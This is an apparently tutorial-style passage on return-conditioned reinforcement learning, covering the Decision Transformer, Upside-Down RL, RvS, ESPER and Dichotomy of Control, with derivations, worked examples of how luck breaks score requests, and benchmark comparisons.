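Their derivation shows where the maximising goes. Suppose we want a higher return but also want to stay close to the behaviour in the data. The best compromise makes each trajectory $\tau$ with return $Z$ more likely by a factor that grows with $Z$:

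$$p^*(\tau, Z) \propto p_{\text{data}}(\tau, Z)\, \exp(Z/\beta)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly high returns count. This formula splits into two:

$$p^*(\tau \mid Z) = p_{\text{data}}(\tau \mid Z), \qquad p^*(Z) \propto p_{\text{data}}(Z)\, \exp(Z/\beta)$$

The formula on the left describes how to earn a return of $Z$ by imitating the episodes that earned $Z$, and the one on the right describes which returns to ask for. Only the choice of target favors high scores, and an operator can change that choice without changing the policy.

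If the nine ways of playing the two-step game are equally common in the data and $\beta$ is 2.4, the formula on the right sets the target score to 6 in 34% of episodes and to 4 in 29%. A value-based agent with a sampling temperature of 2.4 produced the same percentages. That agent could not avoid this random mix of scores, but the operator of a reward-conditioned policy can stop sampling targets and ask for 4 every time.

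Kumar, Peng and Levine also plotted requested against achieved returns and found them similar in most cases. The plot probably covers a narrow range of returns, though, because they drew the targets from $p^*(Z)$, which favours high returns, and by then the training data held only the latest 50 of about 2,000 rounds of experience.

They also tried using the advantage of each action as the target. This version learned much better policies, but it lets an operator ask only for better or worse actions, not for a total return. When they trained on fixed data from a partly trained agent, the version with a target return did about as well as plain imitation.

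Srivastava and colleagues noticed that the return version uses its target inconsistently. In training, the target at each step is the reward still to come, but at run time it stays the same for the whole episode. In the two-step game, a player asked for 4 points who earned 3 at step one would still have a target of 4 at step two, where no record has more than 3 points left. UDRL avoids this by subtracting each reward from the target as the agent receives it.

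The two methods are so similar that Arulkumaran, Ashley and colleagues (2022) treat them as one family in *All You Need Is Supervised Learning*. Dropping the number of steps from UDRL's command gives a reward-conditioned policy, and dropping the whole command gives plain imitation. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) presents a different method despite the similar name. Its extra input describes the reward function, so changing that input changes the objective rather than requesting a score.

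### How the Decision Transformer reads an episode

The Decision Transformer took the same idea to offline data and to the transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. A language model reads a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Chen and colleagues write an episode as a series too, with three tokens per step:

$$(\hat{R}_t,\ s_t,\ a_t) \quad \text{for each step } t \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } T$$

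In training, $\hat{R}_t$ is the total reward the recorded agent collected from step $t$ onward. Chen and colleagues use this instead of the individual rewards because the action should depend on the future reward the operator wants, which can't be inferred from past rewards.

The network then converts each token into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. It uses separate learned linear maps for returns-to-go, states and actions, though for video games a small image-processing network handles the state instead. It also learns an embedding for each time step and adds it to all three of that step's tokens to mark when they occurred.

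Next come the attention layers, which let tokens exchange information. From each embedding, a layer computes three further lists: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output for token $i$ is a weighted average of values:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

A token whose key matches the query well gets a large weight. The condition $j \le i$ makes the attention causal, so each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The model predicts $a_t$ from the output at $s_t$, which can depend on the return-to-go, the current state and everything earlier, but not on $a_t$ itself. Training determines how much weight the return-to-go gets.

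The model receives only the last $K$ steps as input, where $K$ is its context length. Chen and colleagues set $K$ to 20 steps, or 60 tokens, for the simulated robots and to 30 or 50 steps for the Atari games. The models are small by the standards of language modelling, with three layers for the robots and six for Atari.

The training loss compares predicted and recorded actions. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, it is the squared difference:

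$$L = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{t} (\hat{a}_t - a_t)^2$$

For a choice among a few buttons, the loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the recorded action.

This loss does not measure whether the agent achieves a requested return. Training encourages the model to use the return-to-go only as far as it helps predict the next action. In the two-step game with all nine episodes in the data, a model that ignores the return-to-go can do no better than give each move a probability of one third, for an average loss of 1.10. A model that uses it can reduce the loss to 0.23, because at step two the return-to-go equals the recorded move and the model can predict it with certainty. But if every recorded episode were 3 + 1, a model could reach a loss of zero without using the return-to-go. The halfcheetah-medium recordings, where nearly all episodes score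 close to 41, are much more like this second case.

Squared error causes another problem when several actions earn the same return, because the single prediction that minimizes it is their average. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent must steer around an obstacle. It has earned 10 points by passing on the left (action 0) and equally often by passing on the right (action 1). Given a target of 10 points, a network trained with this loss outputs 0.5, and the agent drives straight into the obstacle.

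### Asking for 4

At run time there is no recorded future, so the operator's target takes its place. The loop is:

1. Set the return-to-go to the target, and observe the first state.
2. Feed the latest $K$ steps to the model and take the action it predicts.
3. Receive a reward and the next state from the environment.
4. Subtract the reward from the return-to-go, add the new tokens to the sequence, and go back to step 2 until the episode ends.

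Suppose a Decision Transformer has learned the two-step game perfectly from all nine episodes, and the operator asks for 4:

| | Return-to-go | Tokens the model sees | Prediction | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step one | 4 | 4, step one | 1 or 3, with equal probability | 3, if it draws 3 |
| Step two | 1 | 4, step one, took 3, 1, step two | 1 | 1 |
| End | 0 | | | |

The total is also 4 if the model draws 1 at the start. Random sampling hurt the value-based agent's score but does no harm here, because the subtraction passes the first move's reward on to the model.

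A request for 5 matches no recorded episode, so the network's behavior depends on how it interpolates between 4 and 6. If it starts with 3, it has 2 points left to collect at step two. No recorded player was ever in that position, and taking either 1 or 3 will miss the target by a point. A request for 10 also matches no episode, but a network that has learned to make bigger moves for higher targets would probably take 3 twice and score 6. An operator who only wants a strong player can therefore ask for more than is possible and may get the best result available.

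When the environment gives all its reward at the end of an episode, the loop has nothing to subtract until then, so the model is conditioned on the original target throughout. Chen and colleagues tested this case on the one-legged Hopper. On the medium-replay data, the Decision Transformer's score fell slightly, from 82.7 to 78.5, while Conservative Q-Learning's fell from 48.6 to 2.0.

### The sweep of 2021

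In the original paper's sweep of target returns, requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task and matched most closely on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On some Atari games, such as Seaquest, the model could score higher than any episode in its training data if the target was high enough.

This is encouraging, but all the evidence comes from one figure, with no table of errors, and other groups later measured much larger errors. For the robots, Chen and colleagues also used the medium-replay recordings, which are an easier test than the narrow halfcheetah-medium data.

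The paper's main results come from one target per task, so they give little evidence of how closely the model's score follows the request. For Atari, Chen and colleagues set the target to about the best return in the data for Breakout and Pong, and to about five times the best return for Qbert and Seaquest. They wanted the highest score, so it didn't matter if the model missed a target that nobody expected it to reach. For the robots they generally asked for expert performance, except on HalfCheetah, where they set the target to 6,000, about half of the expert level, because its recordings contain relatively lower returns. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, the model scored 86.8 on the D4RL scale, where an expert gets 100, so it far exceeded the target if they used 6,000 there too.

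### Cloning only the best episodes

A model that always receives a high target might simply be imitating the good episodes and ignoring the rest. To test this, Chen and colleagues introduced percentile behaviour cloning, which ranks the recorded episodes by return, keeps only a top fraction, such as the best 10%, and trains an ordinary imitator on them. The resulting policy is fixed and takes no target.

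The table compares this with the Decision Transformer, imitation of all the data, and Conservative Q-Learning. On the Atari scale, 0 is the score of random play and 100 is that of a professional gamer. The last row averages scores on the medium and medium-replay data for the three D4RL robots and for Reacher, a robot arm that Chen and colleagues added.

| | Decision Transformer | Clone the best 10% | Clone everything | Conservative Q-Learning |
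|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 138.9 | 211.1 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 104.2 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 85.2 | 111.9 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Robots | 56.1 | 56.7 | 39.5 | 43.5 |

On the robots, cloning the best tenth of the data did as well as the Decision Transformer. Cloning only the successful episodes also matched it on a puzzle in which the agent must pick up a key long before it reaches the door. Trained on 10,000 random episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, the clone 95.1%, and Conservative Q-Learning 13.3%. So when data is plentiful, the high score seems to come from selecting good episodes, and setting a target return is one way to select them.

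Atari was different because the data was only 1% of a learning agent's experience, and the best tenth of that was too little to learn from. The Decision Transformer could also learn from the poor episodes, which show how the game works even though their results shouldn't be copied. Conditioning can therefore be useful even if the operator only ever wants the highest score. It has another advantage if the operator wants several score levels, since cloning would need a separate slice of data and a separate training run for each one.

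Chen and colleagues point out that the only way to find the best percentage of the data to clone is to run the resulting agents in the environment, so they present percentile cloning only as a diagnostic tool. Choosing a target return has the same drawback.

There is also some evidence that the Decision Transformer can do more than copy. In a small example, it learned from random walks on a network of 20 points and then had to find short routes to a goal. About 16% of its routes appeared nowhere in the data, so it must have joined pieces of different walks. Unlike in the main experiments, the model also predicted its own returns-to-go, with a built-in preference for short routes.

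### A smaller network does nearly as well

In *RvS* (reinforcement learning via supervised learning), Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) studied which parts of these methods matter. Their network has two hidden layers of 1,024 units and no attention. Its input is the current state concatenated with the average reward per step that the agent should earn from then on. It has no memory of earlier steps.

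They compared it with published Decision Transformer results and with their own runs of other methods. These are the averages over the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Small network with a target return | 71.7 |
| Clone the best 10% | 74.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 |
| Conservative Q-Learning | 80.6 |

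The transformer scores 3 points higher than a much simpler network. The last row also changes the conclusion of the original paper, in which Conservative Q-Learning averaged only 63.9 on these tasks and scored below the Decision Transformer. Chen and colleagues had copied that number from an earlier publication, while Emmons and colleagues reran the method on a corrected version of the recordings.

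Changing what the network conditions on made a much bigger difference. In the AntMaze tasks, the small network averaged 25.6 with a target return, against 19.8 for the Decision Transformer. When Emmons and colleagues gave it the location of the goal instead, its average rose to 53.5. In a simulated kitchen, the same change raised the average from 1.0 to 54.0. They suggest that a goal provides spatial information that helps the network generalise. A target return of 1 for success does not indicate where to go. On recordings of random behaviour, both architectures did poorly when conditioned on return, averaging about 4, while Conservative Q-Learning reached 10.

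These results suggest that conditioning matters more than the transformer, at least for robots whose state is a short list of measurements. Emmons and colleagues did not test Atari games, so the question remains open there. Chen and colleagues found that cutting a Decision Transformer's context to a single step lowered its score from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong. One explanation they offer is that earlier steps help the model identify which of the many policies in the data produced the moves. If so, context could also weaken the effect of the target return, because the model could infer from recent moves how well the player plays and rely less on the target.

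Placing the target beside the state worked here, although Srivastava and colleagues and Kumar, Peng and Levine had both found that multiplying worked better. Emmons and colleagues used larger networks than is usual in the field, and they think that size may explain why earlier studies disagreed. But they mainly measured the highest score, and a network can get a high score even if its target has little effect on its actions.

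Emmons and colleagues tested how one of their models responded to a range of targets, and the result was much worse than in the 2021 sweep. The model was trained on the walker2d-medium-expert data, whose returns form two separate peaks. A target of 100 gave a return of about 70, and a target of 110 gave about 105. Every target tested gave a return that matched one peak or the other, so an operator who wanted 85 could not get it. Emmons and colleagues had to tune the target separately for each task, from 40 to 110, to get their best scores. Chen and colleagues had found nearly perfect control of the same robot, but they used a different network and the medium-replay recordings, which include many of the returns between the two peaks.

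## Gambling, Connect Four and 2048: when the requested score depends on luck

The walking robot that could not score 85 might have managed it with more varied recordings, but more data cannot prevent misses caused by luck. This problem rarely shows up with the D4RL robots, because their simulator has almost no randomness, so the same movements from the same position lead to the same result.

The simplest demonstration, in *You Can't Count on Luck*, is a game with one step and three actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. A small gamble gives 1 half the time and −6 the other half, for an average of −2.5. A large gamble averages −5 and never gives exactly 1. The recorded agent picked among the three at random.

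Out of 600 recorded episodes, about 200 use the safe action, and all of those return 1. Another 200 use the small gamble, and about 100 of those return 1. A model asked for 1 learns from these 300 episodes, a third of which are lucky gambles. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

$$P(\text{small gamble} \mid 1) = \frac{\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12}{\tfrac13 \cdot 1 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \cdot 0} = \frac13$$

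So the model gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

$$\tfrac23 \cdot 1 + \tfrac13 \cdot (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

Six million episodes would contain the same proportions, so more data would not help. In the experiment, a Decision Transformer trained on 100,000 recorded steps averaged −0.02 at its best target. This is close to the prediction, given that its three training runs varied by about 0.24. Conservative Q-Learning, which compares the average outcomes of actions, averaged 1.

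The gambling model has the lowest possible training loss because it predicts exactly what the recorded agent did before earning 1. The losing gambles have a return of −6, so they don't affect what the model does when asked for a return of 1.

### The recorded behaviour, reweighted

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give the general formula. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the recorded behaviour, meaning how often the recorded agent took action $a$ in state $s$. With unlimited data, a model asked for return $g$ becomes

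$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

The fraction compares how often $g$ followed this action with how often it followed the state overall. In the gambling task, half of all episodes return 1. The safe action always returns 1, which is twice the overall rate, so its share doubles from a third to two thirds. The small gamble returns 1 half the time, which matches the overall rate, so its share stays the same as in the records. The formula doesn't measure what an action returns when it fails to produce $g$, so the model would gamble just as often if a failed gamble lost 6,000 points instead of 6.

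The other factor, $\beta(a \mid s)$, also causes a problem, because a common bad action can outweigh a rare good one. Suppose a good lever wins 90% of the time and a bad lever wins 10% of the time, but the recorded agent pulled the good lever in only 10% of episodes and the bad one in the other 90%. Each lever then accounts for half of the recorded wins, so a model asked for a win pulls each lever half the time and wins 50% of its games. Asked for a loss, it almost always pulls the bad lever and wins 11%. Mixing the levers could produce any win rate from 10% to 90%, but the operator can choose only between 11% and 50% because the records contain no returns other than a win and a loss.

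*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves a limit on these failures. An episode counts as a success if it meets some criterion, such as returning exactly the requested amount. A policy that perfectly reproduces the actions from successful episodes succeeds at least as often as the recorded behaviour did. In a one-step task, the relative gain in success rate equals the variance of the success rates across actions, divided by the square of their mean. The three gambling actions return 1 with probability 0, ½ and 1, so the mean is ½, the variance is 1/6 and the gain is two thirds. The recorded agent got a return of 1 in 50% of episodes, and the model gets it in 83%.

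If the actions are almost equally likely to succeed, imitating the successes barely changes the policy. In Russo's example, one lever wins 49.5% of the time and the other wins 50.5%. Imitating the wins raises the win rate from 50% to only 50.005%, while always pulling the better lever would raise it to 50.5%.

The guarantee covers only the chosen criterion, and chasing a high return may not raise the average. Russo illustrates this with 100 levers. One reliably pays around 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but tend to pay close to 0 or close to 1. Imitating only the pulls that paid above a moderately high threshold favours the reliable lever and raises the average. A threshold near the top of the scale favours the erratic levers instead, because a typical one pays more than 0.99 about 6% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for the reliable one. Setting an impossibly high target to get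 the best possible play, as Chen and colleagues did on some Atari games, is safe only if luck has little to do with the highest scores.

### Exact returns and expected returns

In 83% of episodes the gambling model gets a return of exactly 1, but its average return is −0.17. It therefore does fairly well if the operator wanted a return of 1 in every episode, but badly if the operator wanted an average of 1.

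Luck can make an exact request impossible to meet. The smallest example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues has a single action, which gives a return of 1 with a small probability $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. Any agent asked for a return of 1 will average only $\epsilon$, although it can easily meet a request for an expected return of $\epsilon$.

In some tasks, only the expected return makes sense as a target. A game of Connect Four might return 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A teacher who wants an opponent that wins 60% of its games and loses the rest is asking for an average return of 0.2, which no single game can produce. An average can be a poor target in medicine, though, because each patient has only one course of treatment, and a satisfactory average could combine remission in some patients with harm to others.

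When can a model meet an exact request every time? *You Can't Count on Luck* gives a condition for a goal $z$ that occurs in the records, assuming unlimited data and a model that remembers the whole episode:

$$P(s_t \mid \text{history}) = P(s_t \mid \text{history},\ z \text{ achieved})$$

The condition requires that, given the history of all states and actions so far, knowing that the episode eventually achieved $z$ does not help predict what the environment does next. The gambling task violates this condition because a small gamble wins half the time overall but always wins in episodes that returned 1.

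This condition is enough to guarantee success. The paper also presents it as necessary, but a variant of the two-step game suggests that it is stricter than it needs to be. In this variant, a coin gives the player 0 or 3 points at the first step, and the player chooses 0, 1 or 3 at the second step as before. A player asked for 3 can always succeed by taking 3 after a 0 and 0 after a 3. If the recorded player usually took 3 at the second step, whatever the coin did, then most recorded totals of 3 began with a 0. Knowing the total therefore helps to predict the coin, and the condition fails. A Decision Transformer would still score 3 every time, because the return-to-go is the number of points still needed. Luck does no harm if later moves can always make up for it, but the gambling task has no later moves.

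An early version of the theorem also covered models without memory. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample that doesn't involve luck. An agent makes two moves, each 0 or 1, and the goal is to make the same move twice. The records contain all four combinations equally often. In the records that meet the goal, both moves are equally common at each step, so a model given only the current step and the goal picks at random and fails half the time. A model that remembers its first move can repeat it.

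### ESPER: replacing returns with averages

The remedy in *You Can't Count on Luck* is called ESPER, short for environment-stochasticity-independent representations. It replaces each recorded return with the average return of similar behaviour, so that a lucky gamble and an unlucky one carry the same number. Training has three phases:

1. A network reads each recorded episode and assigns it to a cluster. Episodes in a cluster should share a way of behaving but not a kind of luck.
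2. A second network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. An ordinary return-conditioned model trains on the recorded states and actions, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

The first phase does the difficult work. Two helper networks use the cluster $c$ as an input. One predicts the agent's actions, and the other predicts the next state of the environment. The clustering network minimises

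$$-\beta_{\text{act}} \log p(a_t \mid s_t, c) \;+\; \beta_{\text{adv}} \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t, c)$$

The first term rewards clusters that help to predict actions. The second penalises clusters that improve the helper network's predictions of the environment, while that network is trained to predict better. The two constants set the balance between the terms. A cluster containing only winning gambles would let the helper network predict the win, so the penalty breaks it up. Without the first term, the clustering network could avoid the penalty by putting every episode in one cluster.

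In the gambling task, clustering naturally gives one cluster per action, with average scores of 1, −2.5 and −5. A request for 1 now matches only the safe action. In the experiment, ESPER averaged 1 at its best target and could produce averages as low as −5. Among ESPER models trained with different settings, those whose clusters contained more information about chance outcomes in the environment scored worse.

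In an environment without luck, the helper can predict the next state perfectly, so the penalty has no effect. The best clustering then gives each episode its own cluster, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning. On nine D4RL datasets the two methods score similarly on average, with 64.2 for ESPER and 62.7 for the Decision Transformer, but individual results differ more. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, both models received a target of 6,000, which is about 50 on the D4RL scale. ESPER scored 67, which was further from the target than the Decision Transformer's 43.

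### Two games of skill and luck

The other two tests in *You Can't Count on Luck* use full games. In Connect Four, players take turns dropping pieces into columns and try to line up four. The opponent plays perfectly, except that it has a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column when it should. The agent moves first, so it can always win by careful play. It can also stack its pieces in the rightmost column and hope the opponent fails to block. Half of the recorded games come from a nearly perfect player that makes some random moves, and half from one that only stacks.

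In 2048, a player slides numbered tiles around a grid to merge equal ones, and a new tile appears at random after every move. The experiment uses a shortened version that ends with a reward of 1 when the player builds a 128 tile. Any other ending returns 0. The 5 million recorded steps come from a trained player and a random one.

This table gives the average return at each method's best setting. The highest possible average is 1 in all three tasks.

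| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for the Decision Transformer is doubtful. The paper's table gives 0.80, but its text gives a best average of at most 0.2, or a win rate of 60%. At 0.80 the Decision Transformer scores higher than Conservative Q-Learning, but at 0.2 it scores far lower.

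Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of the expected score. If the careful player wins every game and the stacking player wins a fifth of them, one recorded win in six comes from stacking. A model that copied whole games in that proportion would average about 0.73, which is closer to the table's figure. However, the paper's appendix reports 0.24 for a simpler return-conditioned network without a transformer, which agrees with the text. ESPER scores higher whichever figure is right.

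How closely an agent's results follow the requested scores is a better measure of control than its best score. In Connect Four, ESPER could win or lose almost whenever it was asked to. In 2048, an operator could set ESPER's win rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. A Decision Transformer has no intermediate returns to learn from in this game, because every recorded episode returns 0 or 1, so a request for 0.5 matches none of them. Its win rate never rose much above 60%. Training on all the records instead of 5% of them brought ESPER's results closer to its targets but made no difference to the Decision Transformer.

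The averages that ESPER assigned in 2048 matched the skill levels of the players who produced the records. The range of averages the operator can request therefore probably depends on those players' skill, and a dataset from a single player of steady skill would provide only a narrow range.

One attraction of ESPER is that the operator can trust the target without testing it first. But the researchers searched for the best number of clusters and balance between the two loss terms separately for each task, and an operator who can't test the agent would have no obvious way to pick these settings. The researchers also acknowledge that this kind of adversarial training is sensitive to such choices, that the clustering can vary between runs, and that the method may fail where the environment is too hard to predict.

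### Dichotomy of Control

Yang and colleagues raise two further objections to ESPER. Its penalty covers luck in the next state but not in the reward, so a lever whose payout isn't recorded in the state could still mislead it. And because the final model is given only an average score, two different ways of playing with the same average correspond to the same request, and the model may produce a mixture of both.

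Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, drops the return as an input. The model instead receives a code $z$, a list of numbers that another network computes from the recorded future of the episode. Training requires the code to satisfy

$$\text{MI}(r_t;\, z \mid \text{history}, a_t) = 0, \qquad \text{MI}(s_{t+1};\, z \mid \text{history}, a_t) = 0$$

MI is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The history includes the current state. The code may describe what the agent is going to do, but it must add no information about rewards or next states beyond what the history and action already provide.

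A separate network learns $V(z)$, the average return of recorded episodes with code $z$. Yang and colleagues call a policy consistent for a code if its average return is $V(z)$ when it is given that code. They prove that the policy is consistent for every code in the data if the constraints hold exactly, the records reflect the real environment and the networks make no errors.

An operator with such a model could look up the value of each available code and pick the code whose value is closest to the target. The operator would then be requesting an expected return, with a guarantee. Yang and colleagues did not test this. At run time they sample many codes and always use the one with the highest value, so their experiments measure only the best score.

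On that measure, Dichotomy of Control does well when luck is strong. In the two-lever problem, with 1,000 recorded pulls, it found the good lever at every setting, while the return-conditioned model and cloning of the winning episodes both showed no preference. In FrozenLake, a small grid on which the agent sometimes slips sideways, it performed about as well as the Decision Transformer when the records were fairly good, with 30% of moves random. With 70% random moves, it still learned a reasonable policy, while the Decision Transformer barely beat plain imitation. It also generally beat the Decision Transformer on simulated robots with random noise added to their movements, with a larger margin on harder bodies such as a humanoid. Yang and colleagues say that it still can't stitch episodes together.

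### How much luck is too much

Most tasks fall somewhere between a casino and a noiseless simulator. Theorem 1 of Brandfonbrener and colleagues puts a number on how much luck a return-conditioned model can tolerate. It applies to episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and to a model trained perfectly on unlimited data. It makes three assumptions:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of recorded episodes earn exactly the target.
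- **Near-determinism.** Each action in each state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and the chance of anything else is at most $\epsilon$.
- **Consistent updating.** The target falls by the amount of each reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer's run-time loop.

The agent's average return then satisfies

$$\text{target} - \text{average return} \;\le\; \epsilon \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 2 \right) H^2$$

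If luck plays no part after the starting state, $\epsilon$ is zero and the model never falls short of a target that the recorded episodes cover. When luck does affect the score, the model does worst on rare targets, because the episodes that reached them are more likely to have benefited from luck.

As stated, the theorem limits only how far an agent's score falls below the requested one. An agent that scored 80 when asked for 20 would satisfy it, which is fine for someone who wants high scores but not for someone who wants an opponent for a beginner. However, the proof bounds the size of the gap at each stage in either direction, so the same limit appears to apply to overshooting.

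The bound is weaker for long tasks. In an episode of 1,000 steps, with a target that 1% of the records reach, it drops below the highest possible return only if $\epsilon$ is less than about 1 in 100,000. Real agents may do much better than this worst case, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues show with small examples that the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor in general. In one example, a safe action gives a reward of $1 - \epsilon$ and a gamble gives 1 with probability $\epsilon$. A model asked for 1 always gambles and averages $\epsilon$, although it would have chosen the safe action if asked for $1 - \epsilon$.

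Luck causes a different problem when an agent trains in rounds, with each new policy learning from the previous policy's episodes, as in the original form of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) shows that this process is not guaranteed to reach the best policy and can even move away from it.

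Their example has two places, A and B, and one move. The agent starts in A, and half the time the command is to end in A, half the time in B. Choosing "stay" leaves the agent in A with probability 0.6, and choosing "go" takes it to B with probability 0.6. The best policy simply picks the action that matches the command, and it succeeds 60% of the time. Now train a new policy on its episodes, treating wherever the agent ended up as the command. Of the episodes that ended in A, only 60% began with "stay", so the new policy answers a request for A by staying only 60% of the time. Its success rate is

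$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

One round of training has turned the best possible policy into one that barely beats a coin toss, and further rounds leave it there.

This need not ruin the method in practice, because many tasks involve only a little luck. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove that these methods come close to the best possible behaviour if the environment is close enough to deterministic. They treat the Decision Transformer as a single round of such training and also cover Online Decision Transformers, which keep learning from their own episodes. When training repeats without limit, the proof requires either special conditions or a policy that always acts a little randomly. In environments with more luck, they found cases where a tiny change in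 the probabilities makes the success rate jump. Their analysis ignores network errors and limited data.

Štrupl and colleagues also point out that in 2019 Schmidhuber proposed the simple version only for deterministic environments and suggested using expected returns in others. Later implementations still used actual returns in environments that involved some luck, often with good results.

### Returns too rare to learn

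Even without luck, return coverage remains a problem. In a deterministic task from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the number of records needed grows tenfold with every two extra steps. The task starts with a choice between two branches. On the fast branch, the right move earns 1 point per step, but the recorded agent makes it only 10% of the time. On the slow branch, the right move earns half a point, and the recorded agent makes it 50% of the time. After a wrong move on either branch, the agent earns nothing more.

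To return 5, an episode needs either 5 right moves in a row on the fast branch, a chance of about 1 in 100,000, or 10 in a row on the slow branch, a chance of about 1 in 1,000. By the reweighting formula, a model given a target return of 5 therefore nearly always chooses the slow branch, even though the fast one is better. The model is more likely to choose the fast branch than the slow one only when the target is above $H/2$, because the slow branch cannot return more than that. Fewer than one recorded episode in $10^{H/2}$ has such a high return, which for a 20-step task means fewer than one in 10 billion.

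The example is less of a problem for an operator who wants a chosen score. A well-trained model that takes the slow branch when asked for 5 earns 5, because the game has no luck and the records contain episodes that did the same. The model fails only on requests in the upper half of the range. But even moderate requests can take a lot of data to learn. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound for limited data, halving the frequency of the requested return doubles the possible shortfall. The part of that shortfall due to limited data is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of records, so halving it takes sixteen times as many records.

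A network can do better than a table by generalising, since the moves that earn 3 points on a branch are also the first moves towards earning 5. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect this to help when the network can represent only a small, well-structured set of policies. They also see it as the main theoretical advantage of return conditioning over cloning only the best episodes.

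## Multi-Game Decision Transformer: a model that chooses its own target

An operator needs to know which returns are achievable to choose a sensible target. For Atari games, Chen and colleagues used the best recorded return as a guide, and Emmons and colleagues found targets for their robots by trial and error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a target that is too low may lead the agent to imitate mediocre play, and one that is too high may take it outside the data. Setting targets by hand is tedious for dozens of games with different scoring, and requires guessing when a game is unfamiliar.

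In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) had the model produce the target itself. They trained a single network with 200 million parameters on 41 Atari games. The training data were 4.1 billion steps of play by DQN, an early deep-learning version of Q-learning, recorded throughout its progress from beginner to expert. Every reward in the data is −1, 0 or +1, so a return counts scoring events, not points on the screen. Lee and colleagues rounded returns to whole numbers from −20 to 100 and used this scale for every game.

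The trained model scored 126% of human level on the usual Atari scale, and the recorded play scored 101%. Both figures are interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the results, so the model can still be poor at some games. Agents trained on one game each did better than the model.

### Tilting the prediction

In the original Decision Transformer, the return-to-go comes before the state, so someone has to supply it. Lee and colleagues put the return-to-go after the game image and before the action. The network can then predict it, much as a language model predicts the next word, by giving a probability for each of the 121 possible returns.

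These probabilities describe what the recorded players went on to earn from similar positions, and many of those players were beginners. If the agent sampled a return from them and then an action to match, it would just be imitating the records, because

$$\sum_R P(R \mid \text{history})\, P(a \mid R, \text{history}) = P(a \mid \text{history})$$

To get expert play, Lee and colleagues adapted a technique for steering language models. By Bayes' rule, the returns to expect from an expert are

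$$P(R \mid \text{expert}, \text{history}) \propto P(R \mid \text{history})\, P(\text{expert} \mid R, \text{history})$$

They had no measurements of the last factor, so they assumed that it grows exponentially with the return:

$$P(\text{expert} \mid R, \text{history}) \propto \exp\left(\kappa\, \frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

$R_{\text{low}}$ is −20, $R_{\text{high}}$ is 100, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the tilt towards high returns. At every step of the game, the agent predicts the return distribution, tilts it, samples a return, samples an action given that return, and plays that action.

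Suppose the model predicts that only three returns are possible from the current position:

| Return | Scaled return | Predicted probability | After tilting, $\kappa = 4$ | After tilting, $\kappa = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 30% | 38% | 19% |
| 70 | 0.75 | 10% | 34% | 78% |
| Average target | | 25 | 42 | 62 |

With $\kappa = 10$, for example, the factor for a return of 70 is $e^{7.5}$, or about 1,808, and the factor for a return of 10 is $e^{2.5}$, or about 12. Multiplying these factors by the predicted probabilities and rescaling gives the last column. A return with zero predicted probability stays at zero no matter how strong the tilt is.

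The tilt has the same form as Kumar, Peng and Levine's formula for choosing targets, and a $\kappa$ of 10 on this scale corresponds to a $\beta$ of 12 in theirs. But Lee and colleagues' network makes a new prediction at every step instead of subtracting rewards from the target as usual, so the target can fall after a bad mistake.

Lee and colleagues also tried drawing 128 returns from the untilted prediction and keeping the highest, which worked about as well. The best of 128 draws typically lies in about the top 1% of the distribution, so this is another way to ask for a return that is high but still possible.

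### Comparison with plain imitation

For the comparison, Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer without the return. They report that the Decision Transformer did better in 31 of 41 games. Their table of raw scores shows it ahead in 35, but some of the margins are tiny. These are average scores over 16 episodes:

| Game | Decision Transformer | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 5,174 | 1,176 |
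| Asterix | 14,706 | 5,163 |
| Breakout | 291 | 186 |
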